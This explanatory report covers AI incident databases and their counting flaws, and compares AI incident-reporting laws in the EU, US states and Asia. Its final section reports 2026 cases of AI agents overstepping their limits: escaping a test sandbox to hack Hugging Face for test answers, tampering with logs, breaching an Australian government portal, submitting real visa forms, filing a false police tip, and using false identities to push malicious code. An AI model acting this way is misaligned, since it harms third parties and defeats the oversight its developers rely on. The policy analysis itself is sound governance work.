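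Databases also need a rule for when related events count as one incident. If a victim sues a year after an accident, editors of the AI Incident Database attach the lawsuit to the original incident. They can treat a coordinated campaign as one incident and also give a well-documented event within it a separate entry. Sidhu and colleagues say it is unsettled whether one model failing in the same way across many deployments is one incident or many.

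An entry in an incident database may represent one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 entries for 2025 and estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of that total came from two entries, one of which concerned a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

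### Size and growth

The AI Incident Database is growing faster each year. *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023) marked the database's 500th incident in May 2023. The database then grew by about 16 incidents a month, to more than 750 by September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, or about 49 a month, bringing the numbering to 1,618.

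Some of this growth comes from editors searching harder. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that he spent part of early 2026 looking for missed incidents in news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe. Scams using fake video or audio were the largest category added from February to April, with 22 entries. Nine of these came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and most of the nine described events from 2023 to 2025. A plot of entries by the date they were added would therefore show a wave of scams in 2026 that partly reflects one editor's search for missed incidents.

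The OECD monitor is much larger, with about 19,565 incidents and hazards on 3 December 2026. Its total fell from about 17,629 entries in mid-September to about 17,048 roughly two days later. The OECD did not explain the drop, but a likely cause is its relabelling of entries from before November 2024, when it switched to language models. Until the relabelling is finished, long-term trends from the monitor will mix two methods.

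The OECD refers to an "exponential increase" in AI incidents on its overview page, but says on its monitor's home page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true if AI news is growing faster than incidents. The falling share is not evidence that AI is getting safer, because a month with many product launches would lower it too.

### What the news leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a series of filters. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved and record it. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If each of the six filters let through half the cases that reached it, fewer than 2% of all cases would enter the database.

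Some harms are much more likely to be reported than others. If an American chatbot produces something shocking, the exchange can spread on social media within hours and the company may have to respond. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model outside the English-speaking world that penalises people in certain postcodes. Each loss is small, nobody can afford to sue, and no journalist investigates. The company eventually replaces the model, and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

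The AI Incident Database's rules also make slow harms harder to record as incidents. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat a study that finds a statistical disparity as an "issue", not an incident, unless it identifies particular events. This keeps the records precise but excludes the kind of evidence that usually reveals discrimination.

Reporting delays can make the most recent months look safer than they were. Abraham and colleagues found that reports about self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database appeared on average 170 days after the event. The delay varies by type of harm, and for deepfakes since 2021 the median was one day.

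The databases also influence the news they collect. In February 2026, a blog post on the AI Incident Database's website described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the Guardian presented the post as a study in an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Automated collection could then pick up such an article as new evidence of the same problem.

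### How 77 matches became three cases

Mengesha and colleagues ran the same search on the OECD monitor, limited to incidents in the United States that led to death, injury or psychological harm. They found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, which looks like an almost tenfold increase.

Removing duplicates and general stories about the problem left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. The three 2025 cases involved four people, because one was a murder-suicide.

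Much of the difference comes from the monitor's design. It adds new articles to an existing entry for only four days after an event, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate entries. A death might be reported when it happens, when the family sues, and in later articles about chatbots and mental health. High-profile cases are most likely to return to the news, so duplicates make the count most misleading where public concern is greatest.

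The much smaller AI Incident Database contained six individual cases for 2025, including people who had suicidal thoughts but did not act on them. Its editors had already removed most duplicates by attaching later articles to the original incident. Checking the OECD monitor takes longer because users can download only 100 results at a time.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that harm is so underreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents gives a reasonable minimum for most types of harm. That is probably true of harmful conversations, which rarely make the news. It is less likely to hold for deaths that have already attracted wide coverage, where 77 entries would greatly overstate the number of known cases.

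### The news record against compulsory crash reports

California's compulsory crash reports show in more detail where the news record goes wrong. Companies that test self-driving cars must report each crash to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and declare their total mileage every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared the DMV's figures with self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. They describe this period as 85 months, but the dates span only 74, so the exact results need some caution.

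The monthly correlation was only 0.123, which means that changes in one record accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the other. Because news often arrives late, Abraham and colleagues also shifted one record relative to the other by up to six months in either direction. The strongest correlation, at a two-month shift, was 0.199, and none of the shifts gave a statistically significant result, so delay alone doesn't explain the mismatch.

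They also used each record to place every month in one of six stages, from no recorded cases through rapid growth to rare and controlled. The two records agreed in 13 of 85 months (15.3%), compared with about eight (9.7%) expected by chance. Some disagreement was inevitable because the news record had no incidents in 46 months, while the DMV received at least one collision report every month. Even in the other 39 months, agreement was poor, with the records matching in only 13.

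The table shows what the compulsory reports revealed that the news did not.

| | AI Incident Database | DMV collision reports |
|---|---|---|
| Most in one month | 4 | 22 |
| Months with none | 46 of 85 | None |
| Lasting shifts in the monthly count | February 2021, October 2022, November 2024 | April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023, November 2024 |
| After Cruise suspended its cars in October 2023 | Slight rise in incidents | Cruise's collisions fell from 6–8 a month to almost none |

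The shift in April 2020 probably reflects cuts to self-driving car testing during the pandemic, and the one in August 2023 is close to the Cruise suspension. Cruise stopped operating after one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Press coverage surged while Cruise's crashes fell almost to zero, so a regulator who relied on the news might have concluded that the suspension had failed.

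Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Incident Database tends to miss minor events and overrepresent prominent ones, so they treat it as a record of reporting rather than of crashes. With so few incidents each month, two of the six stages never occurred in the news record. They also note that the boundaries between stages are a matter of interpretation, and that other analysts could reasonably draw them differently.

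The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the database. Its entries on self-driving cars include events outside California and some that were not crashes, such as allegations in 2021 that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Many of the collisions in the DMV's records were presumably too minor for newspapers to cover. A comparison limited to serious crashes in California might have shown closer agreement, but officials would still usually have only the news record and be unable to tell which events were missing.

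### What an expert can still learn

Abraham and colleagues argue that the news record can still be useful, because people who know an industry can learn more from the entries than a statistical model can. They try to demonstrate this with self-driving cars.

Abraham and colleagues first excluded Tesla incidents, because human drivers were supervising those cars, and the few incidents outside California, which involved small trials. They then assumed that companies would avoid making their cars more dangerous, so crashes should rise mainly when the cars drive more. On that assumption, they used the articles as clues to when fleets grew or shrank. They identified three events: Waymo's first recorded collision in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its departure in October 2023. They report that these events corresponded to two of the most policy-relevant shifts that the statistical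 analysis had found.

The argument is plausible, but Abraham and colleagues had already seen the DMV data, so the test was not blind. One of them, Sean McGregor, also created the AI Incident Database. A better test would give the articles to specialists who had not seen the crash data. The method would also miss a software update that made cars more dangerous without changing how far they drove. Abraham and colleagues accept that their reasoning identified changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how safe the cars were.

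### What a count can support

The OECD first used its AI incidents monitor to test whether its definition of an AI incident worked on real cases. It now expects governments to use the monitor to spot new risks and to learn what dangerous systems have in common. The MIT AI Risk Repository converts entries from the AI Incident Database into standardised data for policymakers.

Individual entries are often more useful than totals. Several of the Balkan cases involve fake videos of well-known local doctors promoting creams or blood pressure remedies. A medicines regulator in a neighbouring country could warn the public about such videos without knowing how many people they had deceived. One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm can happen, and the articles usually describe how it happened.

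With duplicates removed, a count can also give a minimum number of publicly alleged cases. It cannot show that one company is safer than another. Atherton and McGregor warn that a company with many products will tend to appear more often, and that merging two names for the same company can raise its total without any new incident. A lack of entries from a country is not evidence that nothing has gone wrong there.

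Claims about trends are the hardest to support. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share. Using shares avoids mistaking growth in AI news for growth in harm. But when coverage of one theme surges, the shares of the others fall, even if the harms they cover are becoming more common.

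Incident databases would benefit more from better sources than from better statistics. Abraham and colleagues suggest that governments support independent databases and use them to check what companies report. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would bring in cases that journalists never covered.

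## Laws that require companies to report incidents

Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report every crash to the state, which is why the state's records were so much more complete than news coverage. Some governments now apply the same approach to other AI systems. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

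| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Reports go to | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or EU AI Office | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | EU AI Office | August 2025 |
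| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services; any suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | January 2026 |
| New York and Illinois | Developers of frontier models | Safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities | 2027 |
| China, 2023 rules | Providers of generative AI services | Illegal content | No fixed number of days | Government authorities | August 2023 |

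### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act requires the "provider" to report incidents. The provider is the company that develops an AI system or model and offers it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a "deployer".

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems. These are systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure, and systems that perform a safety function in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

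A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025):

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The OECD's definition of an AI incident has a similar list but includes minor injuries and temporary disruption. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of its terms undefined or vague, which has drawn broad criticism from industry. For example, if an AI system that controls a city's water pumps failed and engineers took three days to restore the supply, the disruption would clearly be serious, but the company could argue that it was not irreversible because the water came back.

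artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the deadlines. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if somebody has died. It is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries.

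After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was a cause. This avoids some of the difficulty of proving what caused a harm, because the investigation comes after the report. Report counts will therefore include some deaths that AI did not cause.

Suppose an employer notices in 2028 that its recruitment software rejects almost every applicant over 50, and tells the company that sells it. The process would then run as follows:

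1. The provider has up to 15 days to report to the market surveillance authority, the national product regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. It can send an incomplete report first.
2. The provider investigates, assesses the risk and takes corrective action. It must not alter the software in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authority.
3. The authority informs the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, and notifies the European Commission.
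4. Within seven days of receiving the report, the authority takes appropriate measures, which can include removing the software from the market.

Incident reporting can reveal discrimination only if somebody compares many decisions. Each applicant over 50 sees a single rejection, which is not obviously an incident, so discrimination could continue for years before anyone notices something to report.

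Some providers have to report less under Article 73 because they already report under other laws. Medical device makers, for example, need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Financial firms also need to report only these breaches, such as discriminatory loan decisions, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The exemption spares companies from reporting the same event twice, but it splits AI incident reports among several regulators, so no single office will have a complete count. Article 73 also doesn't require anyone to publish the reports.

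### Which EU rules apply today

In late 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up enforcement authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, made the delay law in July 2026, days before the rules were due to start. The rules for sensitive uses such as hiring now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028.

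The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems and set most of their providers' duties, but not Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the definition of a high-risk system has not yet taken effect. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, therefore give December 2027 and August 2028 as the start dates for the reporting duty. This is the most sensible reading, and it means that no company has to report under Article 73 today.

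The Commission's guidance on Article 73 is also unfinished. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September 2025. It took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft after the July 2026 changes, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version. The delay gives it time to finish. The draft covers questions that companies will need answered, including how to judge causation and when a provider "becomes aware" of an incident, which is when the reporting period starts.

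The Digital Omnibus also changed who will receive some reports. A company that develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it will, with some exceptions, report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act for the most advanced models. The provider of a high-risk system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine will also report to the AI Office. The AI Office must promptly pass the information to a national authority. A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model will report to a national authority, which must then notify the Commission.

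### The most advanced general-purpose models

A separate duty in Article 55 already applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

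Article 55 sets no number of days. The deadlines come from the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, as the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains:

| Event | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 5 days |
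| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The initial report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved, what evidence exists and how the company is responding. The company then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause, including what the user typed, what the model produced and which safeguards failed. It must also describe any related patterns the company has found, such as earlier near misses.

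Companies must keep their records for at least five years. According to act legal, the Commission wants providers to collect evidence continuously because the relevant information is often scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident.

A provider that has not signed the Code must still report serious incidents, but a regulator would have to show that any delay was "undue". The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The template follows the Code's list of required information, so providers that have not signed the Code can also see what the AI Office expects.

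It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that causes harm before its release. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so some experts think it does not apply. But a Commission official thinks it can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

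Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on one 2026 security incident, and that the Act is also unclear about how severe an incident must be to require one.

### California's critical safety incidents

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models whose training used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

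- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

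A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of several ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control.

Three of SB 53's triggers apply only after harm has occurred. If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, a signatory to the EU Code would have five days to report it, but SB 53 would not require a report. California can get a warning before any harm only through the deception trigger, which has no equivalent among the EU Code's deadlines.

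The law gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text reproduced by the legal research service Counsel Stack. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report only has to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a reportable incident, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

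Members of the public can also submit reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Unlike an EU market surveillance authority, it has no deadline for acting, and the reporting provisions don't require it to act.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office and the state's Attorney General may share them with legislators, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, after considering trade secrets, public safety and national security.

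The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the office to produce an annual summary of anonymised and combined information, with the first due on 1 January 2027. Few companies train models above the threshold, so officials may struggle to describe an incident without revealing whose model it was. The first summary could contain little more than a count of incidents.

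SB 53 also requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This is one of the law's most useful provisions because outside testers rarely see how companies use their own unreleased models. The summaries still depend on the company's own assessment, and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows how much a company's published account can leave out.

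A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Under the AI Act, a company with €10 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million.

### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois take effect in 2027, and both give developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with California's normal limit of 15 days. A shorter deadline gives officials a better chance of responding while an incident is still under way, but the first reports will contain more guesswork. New York's law defines frontier models by the money and computing power spent on training them. It also created an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the rules.

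SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as its own, which developers can then follow instead. Congress has not passed a comparable reporting law, although federal guidance does address control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits.

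### China, South Korea and Japan

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report "illegal content" to the government and to provide channels for users' complaints, according to Wei and Heim. Illegal content in China includes material that threatens state power or the socialist system, so a chatbot's output could require a report even if it injured or defrauded nobody. Companies might have to report a fabricated political rumour but not bad medical advice. A count of Chinese reports would therefore measure something very different from a count of serious incidents in Europe.

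The World Internet Conference also lists newer Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content, on services that imitate human interaction and on AI agents. China is adding rules for one type of product at a time, unlike the AI Act, which covers many types in one law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies with the most computationally intensive AI systems to set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to submit the results of their safety work to the science ministry. The ministry therefore learns how companies manage incidents, but the Act sets no deadline for reporting each one.

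Under Japan's AI law, the government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise companies on what to do, but companies have no general duty to report incidents.

The World Internet Conference found that the 24 countries it assessed were generally strongest at setting up institutions and weaker at verifying that companies follow the rules. The clearest gaps included reporting incidents, reviewing them afterwards and warning other countries. A country can therefore have an AI law and an AI agency but still receive very little information about incidents.

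### The OECD's attempt at a common format

A company that sells the same model in Paris, Los Angeles and Seoul could have to fill out three different forms for one incident. The OECD's common reporting framework, which has 29 criteria, is meant to prevent this. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) argued that governments should agree on a format before they build reporting systems, because aligning the systems later would be expensive.

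The criteria come from four existing sources: the OECD's AI classification system, product recall portal and incident monitor, and the AI Incident Database. Ten were kept because they appeared in at least three of the sources, and 19 were added because they supplied other important details.

The seven mandatory criteria are:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system relates to it, for example as a direct cause or through human error;
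- information about the person submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity, on a scale from hazard to disaster;
- the type of harm.

The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company that made it are all optional. This makes it easier for the public to submit reports, but without a date or system name, officials may be unable to tell whether two reports describe the same event. The same problem produced 77 matches for three cases in the OECD's own monitor.

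One optional criterion covers how widely the system is deployed, with answers ranging from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. This is the closest the framework comes to measuring exposure. The answers can show that a system is widely used, but not how many users or conversations it has, which analysts need to know to calculate a harm rate.

The OECD framework has no legal force, and Perset and colleagues intended it to complement national rules. Countries can make more of its criteria mandatory. The Commission wants Article 73 reporting to align with it. California's law, which came later, lists only four items for a report, and only the description clearly matches an item on the OECD's mandatory list.

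### Who falls outside

Suppose a small company makes a companion chatbot using an open-weight model, and a teenager dies by suicide after months of conversation with it. The chatbot would probably not be a high-risk system under the AI Act, and Article 55 would not apply if the model is below the threshold for systemic risk. California's law would not require a report, because the company is too small to train a frontier model and the death doesn't fit any of the four triggers. The family could complain, sue or talk to a journalist, but no AI incident law would require the company to report the death to the government.

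If the model did have systemic risk, its original developer would have to report the death after learning of it. But the developer cannot see conversations on another company's servers and might never find out.

Most deployers have no duty to report incidents, because the laws focus on companies that develop AI. But the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. This duty is among those postponed to 2027 and 2028. Someone who uses an AI system in private life, even to commit fraud, does not count as a deployer.

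Under the Digital Omnibus, a type of high-risk system that is on the market before the start date can stay on sale without new obligations as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The seller of a recruitment tool launched in 2026 could therefore supply private employers for years without having to report discrimination under Article 73. Regulators will find such older products among the hardest to follow.

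### The argument over wider reporting

J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University think the American laws cover too little. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), a response to New York's RAISE Act, they argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to the danger of an AI agent. They would judge risk by how independently the system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. A weaker model that can make payments may do more damage than a powerful one that only writes text.

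Matias and Zhang's second argument concerns open models. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm, a program that copies itself from device to device. This worm could also change its strategy as it spread. The model's developer would not be able to see the attack, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone from the company that trains a model to the organisations that use it.

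They also point out that no standards yet exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents, so a wider duty to report could produce many inconsistent reports. They want the state to reduce the burden of reporting and set strong rules on conflicts of interest, because the RAISE Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting.

Evidence from other industries supports wider coverage. Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. They cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the aviation regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% that others had filed. AI incident reporting probably needs several sources even more, because a developer,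 a deployer and a victim may each know a different part of what happened.

There is also a good case for keeping mandatory reporting narrow. Officials have to read the reports, and EU authorities must act within seven days. If one chatbot conversation in a million led to a report, a service with 100 million conversations a day would generate 100 reports daily, and officials could easily miss the few that needed urgent attention. Compliance costs small companies proportionally more, which is one of the concerns behind the Digital Omnibus. The worst outcomes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, are most likely to involve the few companies with the most capable systems.

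The strength of each argument depends on what the reports are for. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives several objectives, including early warning and holding providers accountable. Wei and Heim found that few systems have both goals, because the goals call for opposite designs. People report mistakes more freely when they don't expect punishment, but accountability requires that somebody can be punished.

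The EU tries to make companies less reluctant to report by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a report may still prompt an investigation. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until its owner proves compliance could hurt more than a fine. A company that doubts anyone else will discover an incident therefore has a strong reason not to report it.

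Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two goals. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians, alongside a regulator with the power to punish. An AI equivalent could keep mandatory reporting narrow and let deployers, users and smaller developers report voluntarily to a body that cannot fine them.

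California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models, though to the same office that receives the compulsory reports. The EU has an anonymous channel for engineers, contractors and others who work with AI providers, but it is mainly for reporting suspected violations. The EU also has a complaints tool for the public, but it requires people to identify themselves and doesn't accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, so users cannot use it to report a suspicion that a company has hidden a serious incident.

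## Near misses and AI agents that act beyond their instructions

Most AI reporting laws apply only after serious harm. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly did things nobody had told them to do, including breaking into other organisations' computers. Almost none of these events caused the harms those laws list. Governments learned of the events mainly because a company chose to report them or someone outside the company found out.

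### What the agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment it had designed to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An outside inquiry by METR and the research group Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had been using an unsanctioned message board (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

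Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to the break-in the next day and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

On 18 June, US time, another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.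 OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, but the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until 19 September.

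Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by its test models in October. One model had to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts 20 incomplete applications between May and August, none of which the department processed. In another case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic discovered the tip in late September, 72 days later according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, and told the police in early October.

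The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble in its own tests. In July its agents took 19 unauthorised actions in the real world across 10 of 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the volunteer in charge to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI published the findings on 4 August.

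The AISI test is the only one of these cases in which outsiders know both how often agents misbehaved and how many chances they had. The rate was about 8%, although with so few runs the true rate under those conditions could be from 4% to 15%. It is weak evidence about commercial products, because AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. But AISI could repeat the test with newer models to see whether the behaviour is becoming more common.

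The table compares how quickly the developer noticed three of the other events and told the organisation affected.

| Event | When it happened | Developer noticed | Developer told the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July |
| Services Australia breach | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | Early October |

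In the Australian case, up to 55 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, and at least another 29 before it told anyone in the government. A legal deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would shorten only the second delay. For the police tip, nearly all the delay came before Anthropic noticed, so such a deadline would have made almost no difference.

Outsiders uncovered some cases. Four security researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. The researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. Google did not publicly acknowledge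 that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis.

Four companies disclosed about 30 such events between July and October, according to TechRadar's article. Its author, an executive at a security firm, thinks the true number is over 80. Neither figure shows that agents were misbehaving more often. Some of the autumn's disclosures came from companies looking harder. OpenAI, for example, found the Australian breach after the Hugging Face case prompted it to search old records.

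### Why the reporting laws mostly missed them

California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Under the state's law, SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The closest fit is the requirement to report models that deceive their developers, since Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with logs. But that requirement applies only if the deception also reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

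The New York and Illinois laws that take effect in 2027 use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met that definition.

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, according to GovAI, and The Financial Express reported on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the European Commission about their incidents. It is unclear whether either company had to report them. Fischer and Presta point out that the break-in killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and arguably caused no serious damage to property. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice, which both companies have signed, covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document is binding.

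It is also disputed whether the Act covers models in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Act applies to the Hugging Face case because the models escaped and affected the EU market, but no court has ruled on the question.

The AI Office sent the two companies formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). These requests are legally a step before an investigation, as *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm article on Mondaq, explains, though several outlets described them as an investigation. Companies must answer such a request and can be fined for misleading answers, but formal proceedings come later, if at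 all.

The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Officials wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had affected European companies, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessments. A working reporting system would already have given them the first two answers. In December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" so far. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also reported that people familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The same people suggested the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research, in which case it might not need to prove that anyone failed to report a serious incident.

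Australia had no reporting law to apply. The agent "accessed Medicare data without breaking any current law", according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. American criminal law has a similar gap. The main US hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which Fischer and Presta argue is difficult to establish when an AI system acts by itself.

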